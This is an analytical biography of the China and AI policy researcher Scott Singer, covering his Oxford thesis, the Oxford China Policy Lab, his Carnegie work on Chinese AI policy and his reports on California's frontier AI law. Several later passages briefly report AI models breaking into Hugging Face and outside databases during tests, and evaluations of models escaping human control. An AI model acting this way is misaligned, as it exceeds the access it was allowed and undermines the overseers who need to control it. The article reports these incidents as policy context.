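# Scott Singer's career: from the Oxford China Policy Lab to the Carnegie Endowment

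## Education and the founding of the Oxford China Policy Lab

Scott Singer researches China and the governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to his Carnegie Endowment profile, *Scott Singer*, he is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank based in Washington, and co-directs its China AI Initiative. He has also drafted reports on AI policy for the state of California.

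Most public information about Singer's training comes from profiles on the websites of institutions where he studied or worked, and these profiles contain almost no dates. The acknowledgments in his doctoral thesis, which he signed on 10 August 2024, include a few.

### Chicago, Oxford and Taipei

Singer earned a BA with honours at the University of Chicago in economics and in Fundamentals: Issues and Texts, a programme in which students pursue a broad question through a few major books. He then earned a two-year master's degree (MPhil) in international relations with distinction at St Antony's College, Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's profile *Scott Singer*, which was online in April 2024. For his doctorate (DPhil), he moved to Balliol College, where the university's Clarendon Scholarship and Balliol's Marvin Bower Scholarship funded his research.

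In his thesis, *Public Opinion and National Security* (2024), Singer writes of five years in Oxford's politics department, which puts the start of his graduate study in about 2019. He also lists things he would not have believed in mid-2021 about how his doctorate would go, which suggests that he began it around then.

Singer held other jobs before he founded the lab. The Oxford Martin School AI Governance Initiative's *Scott Singer* mentions work for the US State Department, the US Senate and a biotechnology start-up, but gives no dates or job titles, so it is unclear whether these were internships or longer posts.

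Singer first moved to Taipei in 2018. After his MPhil, he spent the second year of his doctorate there on a Chinese-language fellowship at the International Chinese Language Program, funded by the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research organisation. By the end of the doctorate he had read a whole book on contemporary Chinese history in Mandarin. A newer version of the University of Oxford's *Scott Singer* gives his Mandarin level as an estimated C1, the second-highest on the six-level European scale.

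### The doctoral thesis

Singer's doctorate originally examined why states target civilians to reach strategic goals, through war, economic sanctions or disinformation, according to *Scott Singer*, an early profile from the University of Oxford's China Centre. By April 2024 he was studying how technology affects public attitudes to foreign policy. The chapter on Israelis under rocket fire appears to be left over from the original plan.

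In his finished thesis, Singer examines how publics respond to national security problems shaped by new technology. He argues against what he calls the technocratic school, which holds that experts do and should decide security policy. He traces this view to thinkers such as Hans Morgenthau and Walter Lippmann. On that view, the public should matter least on subjects as technical as AI. In response, Singer cites American alarm at the Soviet satellite Sputnik, which pushed the US government into a space race that its policymakers had at first wanted to avoid. He also points to Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy, who proposed larger defence budgets than the military required, largely because voters feared a "missile gap".

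He then argues that the public matters more now because technology has moved security concerns from the nation to the individual. Few people handled nuclear weapons, but a teenager who uses TikTok daily can, at eighteen, vote against a politician who wants to ban it. Singer sees this happening in three ways, each of which he studied separately. People buy technology that has security uses, live in economies that make it, and experience war differently because of it.

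For the first, he ran a survey experiment in Britain about installing foreign video cameras in public spaces. Respondents chose between British cameras and either American or Chinese ones. A 50 percent discount on the foreign cameras lowered the probability of preferring the British ones by 7 percent when the alternative was Chinese and by 21 percent when it was American. Singer calls this stronger response to an ally's discount a friendshoring logic, after the policy of moving supply chains to friendly countries.

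The second study took place in Taiwan, whose dominance in advanced chips is supposed to deter a Chinese attack (the "Silicon Shield"). Singer showed respondents different scenarios of semiconductor competition and asked whether they would accept a higher cost of living to keep export controls. Reading about Chinese competition raised the probability of accepting a 10 percent price rise by 7 percent. Differences by party and age were larger. Voters for the Kuomintang, the party friendlier to Beijing, were 27 percent less likely to accept the rise than voters for the governing Democratic Progressive Party, and people in their twenties were 11 percent less likely than those over seventy. Singer concludes that, in terms of public opinion, the greatest threats to the shield may come from inside Taiwan.

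The third study used the 2014 war between Israel and Hamas. By then the Iron Dome missile defence system had greatly reduced deaths and damage from rockets, but sirens still sounded. Singer compared survey answers across places and found more support for hawkish policies where people had been more exposed to sirens. He attributes this to uncertainty and reawakened trauma. The inference depends on siren exposure being effectively random, because the same pattern would appear if towns nearer the launch sites were already more hawkish.

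None of the three experiments asked about frontier models, so their implications for AI regulation are less direct. Singer argues that elections, political appointments and consumer markets will let public attitudes influence policy there too. He concedes that surveys can't show in absolute terms what Americans would pay to stay ahead of China in frontier AI. He also doesn't assume that public influence would be benign. The British respondents seemed to be motivated more by protectionism towards an adversary than by an understanding of technical risk, and he thinks that instinct could push governments to cut economic ties far beyond the few technologies that are sensitive.

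Singer's thesis, *Public opinion and national security*, is dated Trinity (summer) Term 2024. Duncan Snidal and Todd Hall supervised it, and Robert Trager and David Edelman examined it. The university archive's record has a deposit date of 8 May 2026 but no date for the award of the degree. Oxford's politics department still lists Singer as a doctoral candidate, but the Carnegie Endowment states on its more current page that he holds the doctorate.

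### From the Milk Tea Alliance to Whitehall

The subject of Singer's early articles changed in a similar way. The first ones in the University of Oxford's list are about activists. Between November 2020 and July 2021, he and Jasmine Chia published three pieces on the Milk Tea Alliance, a loose online movement of pro-democracy campaigners that began in Thailand, Hong Kong and Taiwan. One, for the Oxford University Politics Blog, drew on twentieth-century Black anticolonial thought to argue that the movement was strategically important. Another, in the magazine *The Diplomat*, was about the movement's role in Myanmar.

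From autumn 2021 he wrote more about governments, including one article on American diplomacy in Taiwan and another on universal basic income as part of a US strategy towards China. In August 2022, when he was designing surveys himself, he gave China watchers three reasons to ignore polls on Twitter and its Chinese counterpart, Weibo.

A month later, *Britain's Golden Era With China Is Well and Truly Dead* (Singer and Hogg, 2022) argued in *Foreign Policy* that Liz Truss's new government would finish off the friendly relations with Beijing associated with Xi Jinping's 2015 visit to London. Sam Hogg had founded Beijing to Britain, a weekly briefing on relations between the two countries. The forecast about Truss did not hold up, because she announced her resignation less than four weeks after the article appeared. But her successor, Rishi Sunak, declared the golden era over that November,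 as the headline had.

### The Oxford China Policy Lab

The Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL) is a research group at the University of Oxford that studies risks from competition between the United States and China. Singer writes in his acknowledgments that he met a former American diplomat in the Balliol College bar, and that over a few months the two ended up "accidentally starting a full-fledged research center". The lab existed by September 2022, when *Foreign Policy* introduced Singer as "a co-founder and director of the Oxford China Policy Lab".

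Kayla Blomquist, the diplomat, had served in the US Mission to China, where she worked on the governance of emerging technologies, human rights and the use of new technology in government services, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, where she took a master's degree and is now a doctoral student. The pairing made sense because she had worked in US-China relations, which the lab was to study, and Singer brought quantitative methods and an interest in the countries caught between the two powers.

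The lab was based at the Balliol Interdisciplinary Institute, and its early funding was modest. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Oxford China Policy Lab*, an entry in a grants database, lists a $10,000 grant in July 2022 from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on threats to human survival. Tallinn gave the money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers in that field, received it on the lab's behalf.

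In *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023), published on 6 December 2023, the Future of Life Institute then announced a much larger recommended grant of $252,000 for general support, which the lab could spend on whatever it needed. The institute is a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI and other technologies. It and Tallinn were the two funders in a grant round that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) ran in the second half of that year, and the money probably came through that round. Tallinn also co-founded the institute, so the lab's known backers came from a fairly small circle.

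With this support, the lab took on fellows, published a newsletter and held seminars. *Oxford China Policy Lab*, a university events page on OxTalks, lists two seminars from 2024. Hogg spoke in February on the state of relations between Britain and China, and Samuel Seitz and Nicola Leveringhaus discussed China's nuclear strategy in May.

Descriptions of the lab's purpose differ, mostly on who is at risk. According to the China Centre's early profile of Singer, the lab studies the effects of US-China relations around the world. The politics department's profile from April 2024 gives a narrower aim of reducing long-term risks for "third countries", meaning all countries except the US and China. A later version replaces "long-term" with "structural" and adds a focus on AI. (In AI governance, a structural risk usually means harm that comes from incentives and competitive pressure rather than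 a single accident or misuse.) The Oxford Martin School AI Governance Initiative places the risks in the US-China relationship itself. The Future of Life Institute refers to global risk, especially from AI, and the lab also uses the word "global" in its newsletter.

The lab more likely stressed different parts of one programme to different readers than drifted steadily towards AI. The Future of Life Institute's text, which mentions AI, appeared in December 2023, but the third-country wording, which doesn't, was still online the following April. A funder worried about AI would want to hear about it, and a British university has reason to care about countries in Britain's position.

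By 2024 Singer was speaking publicly about AI. He appeared as the lab's co-founder and director on *Scott Singer on AI and U.S.-China Relations*, a podcast from Lawfare, an American national security publication. He and the host, Kevin Frazier, discussed what might limit China's AI ambitions, whether Republicans and Democrats would continue to agree on China, and what could speed up a race between the United States and China to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities across most tasks).

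### Evidence to the Foreign Affairs Committee

The lab's best-documented early product was written evidence that Hogg, Blomquist and Singer submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, which scrutinises the Foreign Office, opened the inquiry in November 2022 into the government's update of its Integrated Review, the document that sets out British security, defence, development and foreign policy. The Oxford Policy Engagement Network, which tries to connect academics with policymakers, paid for the project.

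Their complaint was that Britain did not know enough about China to make good decisions. "The British Government's China capabilities are lacking", they wrote, in a passage reproduced in the University of Oxford's *Evidence on 'boosting UK-China capabilities' published by UK Foreign Affairs Committee*. They made four recommendations:

1. Improve Mandarin skills and in-country expertise from the bottom up.
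2. Improve the government's capacity to devise and coordinate complex policy towards China.
3. Implement existing policies on export controls, research integrity and investment security more thoroughly, using the expertise available and building it where there are gaps.
4. Set up a cross-departmental "China House" to centralise and coordinate all this.

The third item concerns execution. Britain already had rules on sensitive exports and investments, but their effectiveness depended on officials' ability to judge whether a particular Chinese buyer or research partner was a concern, hence the emphasis on language and training. The name "China House" comes from the informal title of the US State Department's Office of China Coordination. The Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining the UK's China Capabilities* suggests that office as a possible model for Britain.

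The exact date of the lab's evidence is uncertain. The inquiry ran from 11 November 2022 to 31 May 2023, according to the UK Parliament's *Update to the UK's Integrated Review* (2022). Another submission, *Written evidence to 'Update to the UK's Integrated Review'* (2022), came out on 12 December, so the lab's may have appeared at about the same time. The committee published its report on 18 December, only five weeks after opening the inquiry.

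It is hard to establish whether the evidence changed anything. *The more reliant we are on others, the less resilient we are* (2022), the Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of its report, backed calling China a "threat" only if a real change of policy came with the label. That is close to the three authors' advice to deal with security concerns directly and avoid inflammatory language, but it was not an unusual position. The government replied on 31 May 2023 and accepted every recommendation at least in part, according to the committee's *Government accepts almost all of FAC's recommendations* (2023). Those recommendations were the committee's, however, and its summaries of the report and the reply don't mention a China House or Mandarin training.

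The diagnosis has held up well. In March 2023 the government promised to double its funding for China expertise, but the problem remained two years later. In a statement to Parliament on 24 June 2025, Foreign Secretary David Lammy complained that "far too few mandarins speak Mandarin" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He announced a new China fast stream for Foreign Office recruits and said the government had trained more than 1,000 civil servants on China policy in the past year. These measures resemble the first of the four recommendations, but nothing connects them to the lab's evidence, and by then many others were asking for the same thing.

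### Singer's departure as director

Singer appears to have stopped running the lab when he moved to the Carnegie Endowment. In January 2025, Just Security described him in a contributor's note as a visiting scholar at Carnegie who "co-founded" the lab, and did not mention him directing it. Carnegie's current biography uses the same wording. Blomquist, by contrast, was still listed as "Co-founder and Director" on the Oxford Internet Institute's website in June 2026. Some Oxford pages still list Singer as director or co-director, but they also call him a doctoral candidate and are evidently out of date. The change probably took place in the second half of 2024, apparently without a public announcement.

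## Research on China's AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment

Singer was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment by January 2025. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, lists him in the Technology and International Affairs Program. He then became a fellow in the same program. An undated biography on Just Security describes him as a fellow still completing his doctorate and as director of the Oxford lab. It was evidently written after California's report on frontier AI policy came out in June 2025, so he may have stepped down as director later than other biographies suggest.

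Singer's co-directorship of the China AI Initiative is probably newer. Carnegie's website shows writers' current titles on old articles, so it doesn't help much with dates. But a blog copied his *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) on 15 May 2026, two days after publication, and the author note in that copy lists him only as a fellow. This is weak evidence, because short notes often leave out second titles. Carnegie does not seem to have announced either change.

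### The China AI Initiative and Matt Sheehan

The initiative studies China's AI industry (including robotics), its regulation of AI, and its competition and contact with the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative*, its staff draw on Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data, bring together experts from the two countries, and try to build up the wider community of analysts. Chinese-language sources matter because much of Chinese AI policy takes shape in untranslated draft rules, technical standards and articles by government advisers. The small team consists of the directors, two senior Carnegie managers and six researchers, several of them visiting or nonresident, who work on subjects from biosecurity to industrial policy.

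Singer's co-director is Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow in Carnegie's Asia Program. Sheehan lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, partly as the first China correspondent for the *World Post*, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan*. His website, *About Matt*, lists pieces from those years about the Lunar New Year migration and about a villager whom police tortured into confessing to murder. He then led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute. His book, *The Transpacific Experiment* (2019), is about the entrepreneurs, students and ideas that move between China and California.

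At Carnegie, Sheehan has mostly studied how China makes its AI rules. He described the process in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) and later traced one set of rules to alarm over face-swap apps. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he found that safety had become a higher priority for the Chinese government but remained tied to geopolitical competition. Singer's Carnegie work starts from a similar premise and relies on documents and interviews, whereas his thesis relied on survey experiments.

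The two have co-written several pieces, including a *Foreign Policy* article on what the success of the Chinese start-up DeepSeek showed about competition with the United States and an analysis of a draft Chinese regulation on AI companions. The draft regulation targets addiction and psychological harm.

### Track 2 dialogues

Singer also convenes Track 2 dialogues, in which experts from two countries talk without officially representing their governments. A convener typically picks participants whom officials listen to, agrees on an agenda with a partner in the other country, and keeps the discussion private so that people can speak frankly. Participants can then take ideas back to their governments.

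By Singer's account, the American side brought technical experts to the official talks in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Unofficial talks beforehand could have exposed this mismatch. The two governments have since set up a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents, which were the subject of a Brookings event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

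Little is public about Singer's own dialogues. The Carnegie Endowment says they are between American and Chinese AI experts, but gives no names, dates, agendas or results. Confidentiality is normal for this kind of work, but it means outsiders can't judge whether his meetings had any influence.

### Control and growth

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, which Singer and Sheehan published with Carnegie on 17 July 2025, is the broadest of the joint papers. It examines what makes the Chinese government tighten or loosen its control over AI, and what the government will do now that Chinese models are near the frontier.

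Their answer is that policy moves in a cycle. When leaders feel technologically weak, they treat AI as an engine of growth and leave companies alone. When they feel strong, they reassert political control. The state of the economy matters as well, because a government that badly needs growth can't afford to punish its most dynamic companies. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four eras:

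| Era | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, trying to catch up | Growth steady at about 6.5% | Heavy investment, few rules |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up, ahead in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Large fines, rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules, plans for a national AI law delayed |
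| Crossroads, from early 2025 | Restored by DeepSeek | Weak, with venture funding for AI start-ups down by almost half | Unsettled |

The sources include Chinese regulations, State Council documents, state media and articles by Chinese legal scholars. For the earlier eras, the notes rely heavily on English-language newspapers and previous studies, several of them by Sheehan.

The best evidence for the cycle is the history of China's generative AI regulation. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules that required companies to ensure the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs. No developer could have met that standard. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version in July was softer, and its second signatory was the National Development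 and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. Signature order is a rough measure of bureaucratic influence in China, so Singer and Sheehan read this as a sign that officials responsible for growth had gained influence relative to those responsible for censorship.

They also offer a reason the censors might have relaxed. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Tiananmen is much less threatening to the party than a post that millions of people see.

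The paper describes 2025 as the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and economic growth had moved in opposite directions. But in the first era, growth held steady while leaders thought China was behind, so the paper's own figures include an earlier mismatch. That leaves one clear swing, from the crackdown to the loosening after ChatGPT, and it has other possible explanations. For example, the crackdown also destroyed much of the private tutoring industry, for reasons unrelated to confidence in AI. The cycle is a plausible reading of a few years of policy, but it would be a stretch to treat it as a general rule.

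Singer and Sheehan don't say which way the government will go, but they expect more control if the economy improves. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), a Bloomberg column, reports that Chinese officials have since announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. That would fit a return to control, but the plans may not lead to a law, as the government had already shelved an earlier one.

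### Safety promises and a safety institute

Two papers from 2025 examine whether Chinese concern about frontier AI goes beyond rhetoric. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer compared two sets of voluntary commitments. Western companies and one Chinese developer, Zhipu, signed the first at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the second, a domestic set, that December.

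Some of the language was identical. Both groups promised to have testers attack their models in search of severe threats, to be open about capabilities and limitations, and to create internal structures responsible for security. The main difference was that the Seoul signatories agreed to set red lines, or risks they would not accept, and to plan what to do if a model reached them. The Chinese text had more on data security and open-source models. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show it was embracing AI.

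He took the Chinese promises seriously partly because the think tank behind them belongs to the industry ministry, and because an earlier pledge from the same industry alliance had contributed to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But companies were slow to keep their promise of openness. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, many of them from before the pledge, in which developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 percent.

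The other paper, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), is about the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its founders presented the association in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the government institutes that test frontier models in Britain and the United States. Singer wrote the paper with Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, who had published a study of possible Chinese counterparts the previous October. The three drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents.

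They found that the association was a network of existing institutions and that its main job was to represent China abroad. It did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Its phone number and address were at Tsinghua University, home to several of its leading figures, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned publicly that AI could eliminate humanity. The network format meant the government did not have to choose among rival groups, some of which had presented themselves on their websites as China's official institute.

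Singer and colleagues think these experts are sincerely worried about catastrophe. They are less sure that the government is, since it probably backed the association largely to take part in international discussions. The paper is therefore good evidence that these experts had gained a platform by 2025, but weaker evidence that they had changed policy.

That October, Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a document from China's most influential AI standards body. Thorbecke describes loss of control as an addition in version 3.0, released in September 2026, but it seems more likely that version 3.0 expanded on a concern already in 2.0.

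Singer has also written about economic policy. *Embodied AI* (2025), written with Pavlo Zvenyhorodskyi, examines China's bet on AI-powered robots. *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* recommends that Western governments study China as a live experiment in spreading AI quickly through an economy. Singer told DW, the German broadcaster, that China was "certainly not" pursuing AI dominance and would instead gain leadership by filling gaps the United States had left. His work has also appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, *Science* and *The Washington Post*, according to his Carnegie profile.

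He was also a writer on the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. The series, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and tries to establish what scientists agree on about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Carnegie credits him only as a "writer", so it is unclear how much of the report he wrote.

### Would China slow down?

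By May 2026 Singer thought serious official talks between the United States and China on AI had become possible. In his commentary before Donald Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing, he noted that Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for extreme risks and obtained results that an Anthropic co-founder found similar to his company's. Singer wanted the two governments to start with methods for testing models. He opposed any deal that traded weaker chip export controls for Chinese safety promises, and he thought each side should withhold details such as the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data.

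On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing", or slowing the development of frontier AI so that safety work can catch up. Three days later, Carnegie published *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), a Q&A with Singer and his colleague Anton Leicht. Leicht focused on the United States, where companies would have to agree on a standard, find someone to check compliance and win over a reluctant president.

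Singer concentrated on verification and China. He argued that pacing requires tools that let companies and governments that don't trust each other show they are keeping their promises. But the science is at an early stage, and "it is not yet clear what is technically possible". China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's appeal as fearmongering. Singer thought this "probably reflects geopolitical dynamics rather than a permanent stance", and that the position might well change as Chinese companies saw more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

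His explanation of the rejection has held up fairly well. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (19 November 2026), Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang point out that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 AI company employees had raised the idea of slowing down in June and July. Chinese media covered those statements, and the government did not respond. Amodei's essay drew an official attack within days. Unlike the earlier speakers, he also called for tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American ones, and most of the Chinese criticism was about those proposals. The comparison is imperfect, because his essay was also more prominent than the earlier statements.

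Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism among Chinese technologists and policy experts about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown could work. Some influential figures said privately that they were increasingly worried and interested in pacing, but Sheehan and Zhuang write that the wider community "is in no way embracing pacing".

The strongest sign of official concern had appeared three days earlier in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. An essay signed Qing Yuan, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to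 jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The warning appears to have been deliberate, since the journal's website repeated it on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?").

But the essay does not call for a slowdown. The website set out its remedies the same day in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a fair and reasonable global AI governance system together"), which proposes speeding up governance until it keeps pace with the technology and building trust through cooperation on uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief and public health.

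People who expect no change can also point to an earlier article on the same website. In July, after OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test, Zhong Yan wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026) ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?") that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. Zhong concluded that countries should improve governance while continuing to develop AI, and that lax American regulation was partly to blame. The article appeared seven weeks before Amodei's essay, so hostility to Amodei can't explain it. Party writers evidently find it quite easy to combine alarm about AI with support for developing it.

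A deeper reason for doubt is that Chinese officials may trust their ability to stop a dangerous system. Lily Kuo, in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), imagines Beijing responding by shutting the system down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. Officials who think this way could conclude from alarming test results that they need to police companies more strictly, but not slow the technology itself.

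Chinese companies have begun to look for the kind of evidence Singer had in mind. Thorbecke reports that DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and that Tencent published independent tests of frontier risks in its Hy4 model. A Shanghai laboratory tested five leading open-weight models and found early building blocks of loss of control. So far the companies have responded with more testing, staged releases and, at Moonshot, a model with reduced cyber capabilities. None has announced a slowdown, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. Singer's forecast had no deadline and could still come true, but by early December the government had changed its language about the risk without changing its position on the pace of AI development.

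## Writing frontier AI policy for California

Singer has studied how China's government makes AI rules, and he has also written advice for California's government while it was making its own. Since 2025 he has contributed to three reports on the state's AI policy, and the latest proposes much stricter measures than the first.

### The veto of SB 1047

The first report grew out of the failure of SB 1047, a bill that Senator Scott Wiener took through the California legislature in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to set up safety protocols before training, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Penalties for harm could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for repeat offences, according to the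 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

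The same month, Newsom asked three people to prepare a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment. The co-leads brought in scholars from their own institutions, which probably explains how Singer, a China specialist at Carnegie, came to work on California law.

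Singer and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford were the lead writers of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The report also credits 13 people with writing and editing and lists five senior advisers, so it is unclear which passages are Singer's. The contributors worked in their own capacity, not on behalf of their institutions.

They published a draft on 18 March 2025, and CalMatters, a Californian news outlet, reported that it was earning praise. The draft's 24 reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who later advised the state on the third report. In the final version, dated 17 June, they added that evidence of risk had grown since March. For example, Anthropic had put extra safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction.

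### Trust but verify

The California Report does not argue for or against any bill. It sets out eight principles and calls the overall approach "trust but verify". The companies that build frontier models know the most about them, so the state should draw on their expertise. But companies also have commercial reasons to play down problems, so people outside them need the means to check what they say. The writers propose four main instruments:

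- Companies publish information about how they obtain training data, secure their models and test them before release, and about the effects of the models once people use them.
- Outside evaluators test the models and get a "safe harbour", meaning legal protection for doing so.
- Employees who report dangers get clear protection as whistleblowers.
- Developers must report harmful incidents after release, and users can report them voluntarily. Regulators then look for harms that existing law does not cover.

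"The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" supports this with historical cases, including the tobacco industry. By the 1950s, independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the companies' own research confirmed the harm. In public, the companies stressed uncertainty and funded organisations that would call for more studies. "Doubt is our product", one executive wrote. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each pack, and weak federal regulation overrode stronger state efforts. In 1998, the companies agreed to a settlement with payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

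Bommasani and colleagues conclude that disclosure is necessary but not enough, because a company can distort evidence that is already public. They also argue that openness can reduce exposure to lawsuits for companies with good, independently checked safety practices.

The point about federal law was timely because Republicans in Congress were proposing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Newsom's office announced the report in June under the title *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025).

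The writers say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives. The comparison is also limited because tobacco companies hid a danger that scientists had already measured, whereas experts still disagree about the worst risks from frontier AI, and the developers may be uncertain too. The tobacco case is therefore a good argument for giving outsiders access to what companies know, but it provides little evidence about how dangerous the models are.

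### What became law in SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, in late September 2025. A few weeks later, Singer explained the law in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), written with Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a Carnegie colleague who worked on emerging technology and national security. They note that the law's text cites the California Report's principles. This citation is unusually direct evidence that Singer's work influenced policy, although he was one of the report's 23 authors and the bill had its own sponsors.

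The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also publish the results of their risk assessments with each new model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Employees who work on safety get whistleblower protection.

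The law includes disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting in some form, but much less on outside evaluation. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and the committee's list of the bill's provisions includes no safe harbour for evaluators. Companies need only describe how they use third parties. Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The committee calls the result "a very light-touch approach". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

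One objection to SB 53 is that it does not require companies to reduce the risks they find to any particular level. They must explain how they deal with catastrophic risks, but they write the standard themselves. A developer could adopt a weak framework, find a serious danger, publish a summary and release the model anyway. The attorney general could fine it for breaking its own framework or for making misleading statements, but not for adopting a weak framework.

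Singer and Phillips-Robins defend the law as "evidence-generating transparency measures". They argue that nobody yet knows which safety practices work well enough for the state to require them, and that disclosure lets officials compare what companies do and write better rules later. The law also requires the Department of Technology to advise the legislature each year on whether the thresholds are still right. This review is useful because a more efficient model could be dangerous without reaching 10^26 operations.

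This is a reasonable defence, but it depends on the evidence reaching the state. Singer and Phillips-Robins themselves warned that the high bar for reporting incidents could leave governments with too little information to deal with future harms. They seem to have been right. A year later, Newsom asked for a wider definition of critical safety incidents to cover the loss-of-control cases developers had recently reported, which suggests that the original definition had missed some of them.

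### A guide to putting the law into practice

The second report, *Trust but Verify: Implementing Frontier AI Policy in California and Beyond*, came out on 10 November 2026. It appears to have been Carnegie's own project rather than one commissioned by the state. Singer is the first of 13 authors and the only lead writer, so his responsibility for it is clearer than for the California Report. His co-authors include Cuéllar, Phillips-Robins and Marta Ziosi, who began her work on it at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

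It starts from an "evidence dilemma", a phrase the California Report had taken from the first International AI Safety Report. AI changes so quickly that governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Singer and his co-authors present SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because it produces evidence while leaving companies free to change their methods. They think the need is greater now than in 2025, because models have since exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and broken into outside databases.

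Much of the report is about how to carry out the law. California must decide which companies to cover, how much detail to require in their frameworks and which incident reports to handle first. Each choice raises the dilemma again. For example, very detailed frameworks would give officials more to check, but they might tie companies to tests that soon go out of date.

The authors also recommend going beyond the current law, SB 53, which they write "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to increase the number of people and organisations able to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces new AI and progress could accelerate sharply.

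They are somewhat generous in describing the law as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim, since it doesn't require any outsider to test a model. They partly acknowledge this by calling for more evaluators. Their argument that the details matter elsewhere is stronger, since New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

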